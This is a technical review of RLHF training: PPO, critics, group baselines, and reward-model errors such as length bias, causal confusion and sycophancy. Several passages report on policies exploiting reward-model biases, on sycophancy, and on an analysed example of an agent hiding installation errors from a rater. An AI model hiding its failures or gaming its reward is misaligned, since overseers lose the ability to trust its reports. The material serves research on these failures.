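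Suppose the reference gives reply A a probability of 0.9 and reply B a probability of 0.1, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. With β = 1, the ideal policy chooses B 23% of the time. This rises to 45% with β = 0.5 and to more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. The ideal policy never produces a reply that has zero probability under the reference, whatever its score. Comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined, but this does not affect the ideal policy because Z cancels it.

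Nobody can calculate Z in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ replies of just four tokens, so PPO approaches the ideal policy by trial and error. DPO uses the same formula to express the score in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so it needs no separate reward model.

### The clipped objective

PPO writes a batch of replies with the current policy and then updates the policy on that batch, often several times. For each token, let ρ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximises the average of

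min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where A is the token's estimated advantage and the clip function limits ρ to a range, usually 0.8 to 1.2.

For a token with an advantage of 0.54 and a ratio of 1.3, the two expressions are 0.702 and 0.648. PPO uses the smaller one, which stays at 0.648 if the ratio rises further, so the token no longer affects the policy update. If other updates have lowered the ratio to 0.7, the expressions are 0.378 and 0.432. The smaller one still depends on the ratio, so the update can raise the token's probability again. PPO therefore limits how far a token's probability moves in the direction of its advantage, but can still reverse a change in the wrong direction.

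PPO's clipping restrains each update relative to the policy that generated the latest batch, so hundreds of small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty restrains this cumulative change by penalizing the policy's divergence from the reference policy.

### From one score to an advantage for each token

To get an advantage for each token, PPO uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the TD errors from that token to the end of the reply:

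A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much later errors count. The table applies the formula to a four-token reply with a score of 1, β = 0.1 and a discount factor of 1. Each value is the critic's prediction before the token, and the value after the last token is zero.

| Token | ln(π/π_ref) | Reward after penalty | Value | TD error | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 |
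|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.7 | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the sum of the rewards from that token on, minus the critic's prediction. For the first token this is 0.94 − 0.4 = 0.54. The reply turned out much better than the critic predicted from the prompt, so the actor makes the first token more likely. The advantage is smaller at the second and third tokens, 0.46 and 0.26, because the critic's prediction had risen by then. It rises to 0.37 at the last token because the critic had lowered its prediction to 0.6.

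The first token has the largest advantage, but it wasn't necessarily the best choice. Its TD error is only 0.08, so by the critic's estimate it hardly improved the reply's expected return. The second token improved it more than any other token before the last, and the third reduced it. The actor still makes the third token more likely, because the good final score outweighs that reduction. With λ = 0, the third token's advantage would be −0.11, and the actor would make it less likely.

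λ sets how much the advantage estimates depend on the critic's predictions and how much on the actual score. Over four tokens, λ = 0.95 and λ = 1 give nearly the same result. Many systems also subtract the batch's average advantage, so a token with an advantage of 0.24 can still become less likely if the average is 0.3.

### How the critic fails

InstructGPT's critic started as a copy of the reward model, and this became common practice. Both networks take in text and output one number, but the numbers mean different things. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) examined the consequences for models that write out a long line of reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer.

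The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with the KL penalty set to zero. A program checked the final answers and gave +1 or −1, so the experiment involved no preferences. Ordinary PPO made the model worse from the start, and its replies became much shorter. The checker ignored length, so they looked for the cause of the shorter replies in the advantages.

The reward model was trained to score only finished replies, and it tends to score an unfinished reply lower the more of it is missing. A critic initialized from the reward model therefore predicts values that are too low at early tokens, and its predictions rise as the reply gets longer. Each rise counts as a positive TD error, and these errors add up, so early tokens get inflated advantages regardless of which tokens they are.

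An inflated advantage causes trouble when λ is below 1, because the inflation can then differ between possible next tokens. Suppose a reply would score 0.5 whether it stopped now or after another 1,000 tokens, and the critic's prediction rises evenly from 0.1 now to 0.5 at the end. Stopping now has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Continuing has a TD error of only 0.0004 per token, which with λ = 0.95 gives an advantage of about 0.008. The end token therefore has a much larger advantage than any other token, although stopping doesn't improve the score. With λ = 1, both options would have an advantage of 0.4, and inflation that is equal for every possible next token does little harm because it cancels on average.

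A λ below 1 also weakens the critic's training. The critic's target for a prefix is its current prediction plus the advantage, and the final reward's weight in this target is multiplied by λ for each remaining step. At λ = 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of 0.6%, and one 1,000 tokens away has practically none. The rest of the target comes from the critic's predictions for later tokens, so errors in those predictions spread to earlier tokens, where the actual reward has little effect. The default of 0.95 came from games and simulated robots, where rewards usually arrive throughout an episode.

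Yuan and colleagues fix each problem separately, in a method they call VC-PPO (value-calibrated PPO).

- Value pre-training: before reinforcement learning, the policy stays frozen and writes replies, and the critic learns to predict their final rewards with λ = 1.
- Separate λ values: during reinforcement learning, the critic keeps λ = 1 so that the reward reaches every token, while the actor uses a lower λ to reduce noise.

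On recent problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with replies limited to about 8,000 tokens, models trained with ordinary PPO answered correctly 5.6% of the time, compared with 41.9% for VC-PPO. VC-PPO also stopped the replies from collapsing in length. With the critic's λ kept at 1, setting the actor's λ to 0.95 or 0.99 gave 41.3% and 41.9% respectively, but setting it to 1 gave only 29.4%. Pre-training the critic for 100 steps gave better AIME results than 50 or 150 steps after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that the critic overfits beyond 100 steps.

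The best λ may also be much closer to 1 than the values most researchers try. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888, which leaves 40% of the final reward after 8,192 tokens. The lower value clearly improved training on a set of reasoning tasks.

### Pre-training the critic on preference data

In decoupled value policy optimisation (DVPO), Huang and colleagues also pre-train the critic, but then freeze it. They argue that the reward model is fixed once the preference data are collected, so a critic that learns from it during reinforcement learning learns nothing more about what people want. They therefore skip the reward model and fit a value model to the same data. The value model learns by TD errors to predict the final score from each prefix. It also sees some of the policy's answers to other questions, which indicate how that policy behaves.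 PPO then uses its predictions in place of advantages. DVPO trains one network instead of two during reinforcement learning, and it reduced memory use by 30–40% and training time by 30–45%.

They trained several models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model, rather than a person, scored several replies to each prompt. Turning the scores into pairs of chosen and rejected replies worked about as well. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark where another language model judges the replies, DVPO raised an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 from 20.6 to 39.2, compared with 36.3 for PPO. When they started from an untuned model of the same size, DVPO and PPO scored almost the same, at 11.8 and 11.7.

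The argument that the two approaches are equivalent is weaker than these results. It assumes that the frozen value model stays accurate as the policy trains, but a prefix's value depends on which policy finishes the reply, and the policy changes during training. Scoring the policy's new replies provides information about its current behaviour, though it adds none about human preferences. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed critic may fail when conditions change a lot, and suggest updating it periodically.

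### Replacing the critic with other replies

For language models, the average score of several replies to the same prompt estimates the prompt's value and can serve as a simpler baseline than a critic. A model can answer the same prompt as often as needed, whereas a robot can rarely return to exactly the same state.

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) both use this idea. RLOO, which Ahmadian and colleagues proposed for human feedback in 2024, subtracts the average score of the other replies from each reply's score. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four replies score 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. RLOO gives them advantages of 0.67, 0.13, −0.4 and −0.4. For GRPO, the group average is 0.5, so the differences are 0.5, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.3, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.33 gives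 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. Before this division, the two methods' advantages differ only by a constant factor.

Every token in a reply gets the same advantage, so the correct first half of a failed proof becomes less likely along with the error. If all replies to a prompt get the same score, there is nothing to learn from them. This often happens with checkable answers when a problem is too hard or too easy. Learned rewards rarely tie exactly, but dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences between them. If two replies score 0.501 and 0.499, their advantages become +1 and −1, even if the difference is just noise in the reward model.

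Despite these drawbacks, group averages became the standard for training reasoning models after the success of DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. They avoid the memory and computation that a second large network requires, and they can't be miscalibrated in the way a critic can. Estimating a separate advantage for each token may also matter less than it seems, because with λ = 1 the critic's prediction is only a baseline, and subtracting it doesn't change the average update. A better critic reduces the noise in the updates, but so does averaging over more replies.

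Repeated updates on the same batch may also have caused failures that were attributed to the critic. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, reviewed 74 of their own training runs on mathematics, counting a run as failed if the randomness of the policy's choices collapsed or grew out of control. Of the 29 runs that updated the policy several times on each batch, 23 failed, compared with 8 of the 45 that made a single update. All seven single-update runs of PPO with a trained critic and a full set of checked answers were stable. The runs also differed in their starting models, reply lengths and rewards, so the number of updates may not fully explain the difference.

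### Bringing the critic back

Work from 2026 has tried to make critics good enough to be worth using. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong et al., 2026) argues that an ordinary critic does too little computation to predict the outcome of a long argument, because it makes only one pass through the network. Results from complexity theory show that, under standard assumptions, some value functions are too hard to compute this way, but those results concern specially constructed problems and may not apply to ordinary text. The paper's experiment is more convincing. Critics with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters all made errors of about the same size when predicting the success of one fixed policy, and their accuracy varied a lot with the random seed.

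Their alternative, GenAC (generative actor-critic), has the critic write out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate, because a weak model may fail to complete a prefix that a strong one can. The critic is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer its prediction is to the actual result. Larger critics made smaller errors. An 8-billion-parameter critic had a mean squared error of 0.051, while the much more capable GPT-5, without this training, had 0.129. Each iteration requires about 2.1 times the computing resources of an ordinary PPO iteration.

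Venkatraman and colleagues give the critic information that the policy doesn't have. This is legitimate as long as the information doesn't depend on the token being judged, because the critic's prediction is then still a baseline. On Sudoku, an ordinary critic did worse than the group average, but a critic that could see the solved grid did better than both. On a task about predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, an ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average, but a critic that could read three other replies to the same prompt, along with their rewards, outperformed it. This critic doesn't need a known answer, so it could work with a learned reward, although the researchers did not test this.

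They also propose a compromise called TETHER, whose baseline is (1 − w) times the average reward of the other replies plus w times the critic's prediction. The weight w starts at 0, and after each batch the system moves it towards the value that would have best predicted the rewards. TETHER beat an ordinary critic on all four tasks but did worse than the group-average baseline on Sudoku.

The critic's training loss also matters. A standard critic minimises squared error. In *Start Classifying* (2026), the critic instead predicts a distribution over 101 small ranges of values and trains like a classifier, with some of the target probability assigned to neighbouring ranges. PPO uses only the mean of this distribution. On one set of AIME problems, the average advantage was −0.60 for wrong replies and +0.23 for correct ones with the standard critic, compared with about −0.46 and +0.46 with the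 new critic. Unequal sizes alone don't show that a critic is inaccurate, since −0.60 and +0.23 would average to zero if 72% of the replies were correct. There is stronger evidence from a test that continued each prefix 256 times to measure its true chance of success. The new critic's predictions were closer to the measured values, especially for prefixes that usually led to failure, which the standard critic overrated.

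The case for a critic is strongest when each attempt takes a lot of time or compute. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 122 billion parameters to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal, some of which took more than 300 commands. The reward was the number of automatic tests the model's work passed, divided by 20. With a critic, one attempt per task was enough. A group average would have required several attempts at every task, and training would have had to wait for the slowest one.

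The researchers trained the critic for a full pass over another set of tasks before the main run, and its predictions accounted for most of the variation in reward from then on. Without this pretraining, a critic initially added far more noise than it removed. But in experiments on a smaller model, a higher learning rate made the critic accurate sooner without improving the policy's reward. The researchers concluded that the tasks and their tests were limiting the policy.

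The table compares critics with group averages within each study. All scores are percentages. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, avoids groups in which every reply gets the same reward.

| Study | Source of reward | Benchmark | With a critic | With group averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Preference data | Arena-Hard, Llama 3 8B | PPO 36.3, DVPO 39.2 | GRPO 34.1 |
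| Huang and colleagues | Preference data | Arena-Hard, Mistral 7B | PPO 19.4, DVPO 24.7 | GRPO 21.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Checked answers | AIME | PPO 5.6, VC-PPO 41.9 | GRPO 35.8 |
| Shan and colleagues | Checked answers | Six mathematics sets | VC-PPO 50.4, GenAC 51.9 | GRPO 50.2, RLOO 49.9 |
| *Start Classifying* | Checked answers | Five mathematics sets | PPO 15.9, classifying critic 18.7 | DAPO 16.0 |
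| Yang and colleagues | Automatic tests | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | PPO 64.0 | GRPO 51.7 |

Improved critics do better in every row, but some of the comparisons are uneven. GenAC beat GRPO by 1.7 points with a critic that needs much more compute. The terminal model scored 64.0% after three passes through the training tasks, while the GRPO run scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps.

Only Huang and colleagues used rewards from preferences, and in their tests an ordinary PPO critic did better than the group average with one model and worse with the other. The remaining tests, and those of Venkatraman and colleagues, used answers that a program could check. Such rewards suit a critic well because its prediction can be read as the probability of success, whereas a learned reward passes its errors on to the critic. The newer critics may well help with preference rewards too, but these experiments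 don't test that.

### A critic as the reward

Li and colleagues asked whether a good critic could replace the reward. Near the end of a reply, a critic trained on checked answers approximates the probability that the reply is correct. Their method, RFPO (reward-free policy optimisation), freezes such a critic and uses its prediction at the last token as the reward. The name "reward-free" applies only to the final stage of training, because the critic first learned from about 563,000 replies that a program had checked.

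Given a correct and an incorrect reply from the policy at around the point where RFPO began, the critic scored the correct one higher 96% of the time. But it was biased against longer replies, giving them lower scores than shorter replies to the same problem with the same outcome. When the researchers trained a policy on the raw score, replies became 73% shorter within 100 steps, and the model in effect stopped reasoning.

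They then estimated the effect of length separately for correct and incorrect replies and subtracted it from the score. One policy trained on the corrected score reached 29.2% on the 2026 AIME problems, above the 25.0% peak of PPO with a real checker, but later fell below that peak. The other runs with corrected scores also declined. Replies grew shorter or longer depending on the strength of the correction, as the policy exploited the remaining bias.

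In the run with the clearest decline, the share of replies that finished within the length limit fell from 36% to 2%, and the critic became worse at distinguishing correct replies from incorrect ones. The critic's parameters hadn't changed, but the policy had started producing a kind of reply that was rare in the critic's training data.

The version that worked gives a reward of 1 if the corrected score exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, so raising the score further above the threshold adds no reward. Three runs with this reward stayed stable for more than 300 steps. On four benchmarks, one of the resulting models averaged 41.1%, compared with 41.8% for PPO with a checker and 40.0% for their starting model. RFPO thus roughly matched PPO, but both improved so little that they had little room to differ.

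Even the yes-or-no reward became less accurate. At first, it accepted up to one percentage point more replies than the checker did, but after 300 steps the gap was about five points. None of these runs used a KL penalty, so they don't show whether one would have limited the exploitation. The researchers could measure the gap because they had a checker for mathematics. With a reward model fitted to human preferences, they would have needed new human judgements to find it.

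## Errors the reward model takes from its data and raters

The critic that Li and colleagues used as a reward was biased against long replies, and policies trained on it soon exploited the bias. Reward models fitted to human comparisons have similar faults. These errors are systematic, so they do not average out over more comparisons as random mistakes do. They can come from the data, when an irrelevant feature happens to accompany good behaviour, or from raters who consistently favour something other than the quality the reward model is meant to capture.

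### Features that only accompany good behaviour

Suppose a robot feeds a patient with a spoon, and d is the spoon's distance in front of the patient's mouth, in centimetres. The true reward is −|d|, which is highest when the spoon reaches the mouth. If the spoon comes from the front in every recorded attempt, d is never negative, so the reward model could learn −d, which fits the comparisons equally well. The two formulas differ only when the spoon is behind the mouth, where d is negative. At d = −10, the true reward is −10, but the learned reward is +10, higher than the 0 for reaching the mouth.

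*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports this error in a simulated feeding robot. Causal confusion means that a learned reward relies on features that accompany good behaviour in the data but don't make it good. The researchers also trained a simulated arm to reach a target and a robot to scratch an itch on a person's arm. They recorded runs by adding different amounts of noise to an expert policy, and a program used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs for each task.

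| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The policies scored highly on the learned rewards they were trained on, so the reinforcement learning algorithm was not at fault. The reaching arm earned a learned reward of 45.0, while the agent trained on the true reward would have earned only 3.4. The arm had folded up and was spinning very fast. In the recorded runs, reward was slightly higher when the joints moved faster, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. None of those runs included such fast spinning, and at that speed the small weight produced a large reward.

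The number of comparisons also makes the data look more varied than they were. There are 52,326 possible pairs among 324 runs, and the test pairs came from 60 other runs. High accuracy on the test pairs is weak evidence that the reward model is accurate on behaviour that neither set contains.

Removing the joint angles and velocities from the reward model's input greatly improved the reaching arm. This kind of fix didn't help the feeding robot, because the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the true reward depends on. For the scratching task, more data, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers gave the reward model a ready-made signal for a successful scratch.

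A reward model can also go wrong because it lacks information that the labels depend on. In a separate test of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model. The robot still brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the food was visible. An agent with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the policy could do the task without seeing the food.

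### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

All the comparisons in these experiments were collected before the agent's training began. If a rater had seen the arm spinning, a few more comparisons might have corrected the reward model. But collecting comparisons during training can produce a reward model that works only for the agent it was trained alongside.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested for this by freezing each reward model at the end of training and using it to train new agents from scratch. Ibarz and colleagues had already run a small test of this kind on Atari games. In McKinney and colleagues' main experiment, a simulated two-legged runner learned from 2,000 comparisons made by a program, using SAC with relabelling. The researchers varied how long the original agent trained between batches of comparisons,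 up to a total of 8 million steps. For each setting, they ran the reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each resulting reward model.

When the original agents trained longer, they earned more true reward, but the new agents earned less. A likely reason is that the better-trained original agents mostly ran well, so the program's comparisons gave the reward model few examples of the stages between flailing and running, which a new agent has to pass through.

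A second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid divided into an inner and an outer room, where the true reward was for staying in the inner room. The original agents seldom visited the outer room, so the comparisons contained little information about it, and a single reward network sometimes gave an outer cell a higher reward than any inner cell. Some of the new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

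When the researchers averaged the rewards from five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original. If one network gives an unvisited cell a reward of 15 and the other four give it 0, the average is 3, so an agent would still prefer an inner cell worth 10. The original agents performed about equally well with one network or five, so the problem would not have shown in their scores.

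These environments are simple, and in another small grid, longer training did not harm the new agents. If the original agent already does its job, its developers can also keep the policy and discard the reward model. That isn't possible in the basic InstructGPT pipeline, which always trains a policy on a reward model that is already frozen.

### Asking raters for their reasons

More varied data can separate a relevant feature from an irrelevant one, and so can asking the rater why one clip is better. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested this on a simulated robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes, one red and one blue. In the training data, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up or pull it, and always blue when the task was to push or place it. A reward model could therefore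 get every training answer right by using colour instead of size. The researchers swapped the colours for the test.

Each training comparison came with a sentence giving the reason for the choice, which was that the cube was larger. The method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn this sentence into a direction in the space where the reward model represents clips. It then splits the reward into a part along that direction and a part for everything else. One version trains the first part to predict the rater's choice and penalises any difference between the two clips in the second part.

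For example, suppose the preferred clip gets 2 for size and 3 for everything else, including colour, while the other clip gets 1 for each. The totals are 5 and 2, so an ordinary reward model already predicts the choice with 95% confidence, and training changes it little. ReCouPLe calculates confidence from only the size difference of 1, which gives 73%, so training continues to strengthen the size part. It also penalises the squared difference of 4 in the other part, which weakens the effect of colour.

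The table shows how often the reward models ranked the clips correctly after the colour swap, when they worked from camera images.

| Task | One task, no reasons | Four tasks, no reasons | Four tasks, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 16.7% | 53.3% | 96.0% |
| Push | 61.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Place | 46.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Pull | 5.3% | 58.7% | 98.0% |

Accuracies of 16.7% and 5.3% are far worse than guessing, so those reward models must have been relying mainly on colour. Training on all four tasks together helped even without reasons, probably because the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two. Adding reasons then removed most of the remaining errors. Not every comparison needs a reason. In a version that used the cubes' measured positions instead of images, giving reasons for a quarter of the comparisons raised accuracy on the picking task from 54.0% to 78.3%,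 and giving them for all comparisons raised it to 82.0%.

However, a program supplied both the answers and the reasons, and every reason named the right feature. People don't always know why they prefer something. A rater drawn to long replies might sincerely say the longer one was more thorough, and training on that reason would reinforce the bias.

### Longer replies

Length was one of the first biases that researchers measured in detail in language models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models using PPO and three sets of comparisons: human comparisons of long answers to questions (WebGPT), preferences inferred from votes on technical answers at Stack Exchange, and comparisons of artificial dialogues (RLCD). On WebGPT, the average reply grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

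To measure how much of the increase in reward came from length, the researchers grouped replies whose lengths differed by at most 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the groups, so length accounted for about 98% of the increase. Length accounted for 73% of the increase for the dialogues and 47% for the technical answers, which were already close to the length limit before PPO.

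They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored replies only on length, with the highest score at a set target. A panel of simulated judges built from language models compared each trained model's replies with those of the model before PPO.

| Data | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length formula |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 58% | 59% |
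| RLCD | 63% | 64% |

A preference for long replies among the judges may explain part of this result, but not all of it. Picking the longest of eight replies from the original WebGPT model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. Training on the length formula produced shorter replies, averaging 118 tokens, with a higher win rate. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so PPO reached the target with more descriptive replies.

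Balancing the WebGPT data so that longer and shorter replies won equally often removed the correlation between length and reward. But the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than chance, so it had learned little besides length before. Raters' preference for longer answers is partly justified, since these often contain more useful information, but it becomes a problem when a policy can make its answers longer without adding information.

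### Replies that agree with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear, for example by confirming a false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 describe how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A logistic regression on these features predicted the raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

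Each feature on its own changed the probability that raters preferred a reply by at most about six percentage points. Raters favored replies that agreed with the user, and agreement was consistently among the features with the largest effects, but they also favored truthful replies.

The researchers also wrote prompts based on 266 misconceptions and used them to test the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the persuasive replies, because the corrections gave no explanation and each persuasive reply was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the persuasive reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

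People showed a similar pattern. Five crowd workers compared each pair without internet access, so they could only judge which reply sounded right. They usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was hard to recognise. They had no stake in the false belief, so a wish for flattery can't explain their errors.

Reinforcement learning against the Claude 2 reward model made the policy more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But the policy repeated mistakes less often when the researchers instead generated up to 32 replies and picked the one that the reward model scored highest. So a preference for agreement in the data doesn't by itself determine how the policy will behave after optimisation.

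### Judging from a partial view

The crowd workers could read everything in the replies but couldn't check it. Raters of an AI agent may not even see everything the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses an example in which an agent installs software and a human sees only the log. The agent can add a command that discards error messages, so a failed installation leaves the same log as a successful one. The human has to guess how likely it is that a log without error messages hides an error.

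As an invented example of what training would favour, suppose that an installation works half the time, that success is worth 1 and failure −1, and that discarding the messages carries a penalty of 0.2 because it makes the fault harder to repair. The agent can also print detailed proof whenever the installation works, with a visible time penalty of 0.3. A trusting rater believes that 10% of quiet logs come from failed installations, and so values a quiet log at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A suspicious rater, who puts the figure at 70%, values it at −0.4.

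| What the agent does | True value | Value to the trusting rater | Value to the suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the log alone | 0 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Discards error messages | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Prints proof of success | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Neither rater's answers lead the agent to the best behaviour, which is to leave the log alone. The agent learns to hide its failures when it is trained on the trusting rater's answers. If it is trained on the suspicious rater's answers, it learns to waste time on proof, and hiding failures still looks better than showing them.

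If raters judge by what they believe happened, a reward model with unlimited comparisons learns the value they believe the behaviour has, and the trained policy maximises that believed value. If this policy has a lower true value than the best policy, its believed value is still at least as high. Raters must therefore either overestimate it more than the best policy, as with the hidden errors, or underestimate it less, as with the printed proof. More answers from raters who see the same information don't help, but showing them what actually happened does.

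### How a small preference becomes a large one

A reward model that learns a slight preference for agreement can produce a policy that is more than slightly sycophantic. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace this effect mathematically from the comparisons to the policy. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

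The first step is to convert raters' comparisons into a reward gap. Only pairs with one agreeing reply and one correcting reply show how raters value agreement against correction. If raters choose the agreeing reply with probability P, the score difference under the Bradley-Terry model is the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). A preference of 60% gives ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds over all such pairs that the reference policy would produce. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters exactly, this average equals the difference between the mean rewards of agreeing and correcting replies.

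Correcting replies can get a higher mean reward than agreeing ones even when raters choose the agreeing reply in most comparisons. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine tenths of the pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where the correction is excellent. The log-odds of choosing the agreeing reply are 0.41 and −4.60, and their weighted average is −0.09, so correcting replies get the higher mean reward.

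If the model doesn't fit exactly, the bias guarantees a positive gap only if it exceeds a margin of error. The margin is e/(c(1 − c)), where e is the average error in the predicted probabilities for these pairs, and all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between c and 1 − c. With e = 0.05 and c = 0.2, the margin is 0.31, so an average bias of 0.41 would guarantee a gap of at least 0.09.

The second step is optimisation. As before, the ideal policy under a KL penalty weights each reply's reference probability by exp(r/β). Suppose the reference policy agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, every agreeing reply scores 0.41 and every correcting reply scores 0. With β = 1, the odds of agreement rise from 0.43 to 0.43 × 1.5 = 0.64, so the probability rises from 30% to 39%. In general, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 to the power 1/β, which grows as β gets smaller and the penalty weaker.

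| Penalty strength β | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Probability of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 49% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 96% |

Raters preferred agreement only 60% of the time, but with β = 0.1 the policy agrees almost always. This happens without any further mistake, because the policy is trained to maximise an average score. Every agreeing reply gets a small advantage, which outweighs the penalty if the penalty is low.

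When replies within a group have different scores, the direction of the change depends on the average of exp(r/β) in each group. Agreement increases exactly when this average is higher for agreeing replies:

change in probability = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀)/Z

Here p is the reference policy's probability of agreeing, M₁ and M₀ are the averages for agreeing and correcting replies, and Z is the average over all replies. The sign depends on the mean scores when the penalty is strong, but a few very high scores can determine it when the penalty is weak.

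For instance, suppose every correcting reply scores 0.5, while 98% of agreeing replies score 0 and 2% score 3, so that agreeing replies average only 0.06. If the policy initially agrees 30% of the time, training lowers that rate to 26% with β = 1 but raises it to 59% with β = 0.5. Someone who tested the policy only after light training (β = 1) would therefore wrongly expect stronger training (β = 0.5) to reduce agreement too.

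Shapira and colleagues point out that the factor p(1 − p) also means that training changes a reference policy little if it almost never agrees. A weaker penalty reduces this protection. With the scores from the table, training raises a reference policy's 1% rate of agreement to 1.5% with β = 1 but to 37% with β = 0.1.

The researchers measured how common such gaps are using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher mean score for roughly 30–40% of the prompts, so the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several replies from a language model, having more candidates increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher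 and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops optimisation from increasing agreement on a prompt is

λ = β ln(M₁/M₀)

or zero if this is negative. In the example with scores of 0.41 and 0, λ is 0.41 for every β, which cancels the gap and leaves agreement at 30%. They proved that, among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would produce. It therefore gives up as little as possible, by that measure, of what the training would otherwise achieve.

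The guarantee only prevents an increase in sycophancy, so the policy stays as sycophantic as it was before. Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would also take too much computation, so the researchers suggest a single value for all prompts with false beliefs. More seriously, the method needs a detector that can tell when a user's belief is false and when a reply endorses it. A reply can endorse a belief subtly, for example by leaving out inconvenient facts, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The researchers did not train a policy with their penalty, though earlier work had reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal when choosing among several replies.

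### How much sycophancy comes from preference training

The theory explains how preference training can increase sycophancy, but not how much it usually does. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three openly documented language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their three tests covered giving up correct answers under pressure, echoing the user's opinions, and sparing the user's feelings when giving advice.

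In all nine combinations of model and test, the model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterward. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and left it the same or lowered it in the other five. The average change over all nine was about 0.3 points. A final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable answers produced one of the largest increases, 11.7 points on the opinion test.

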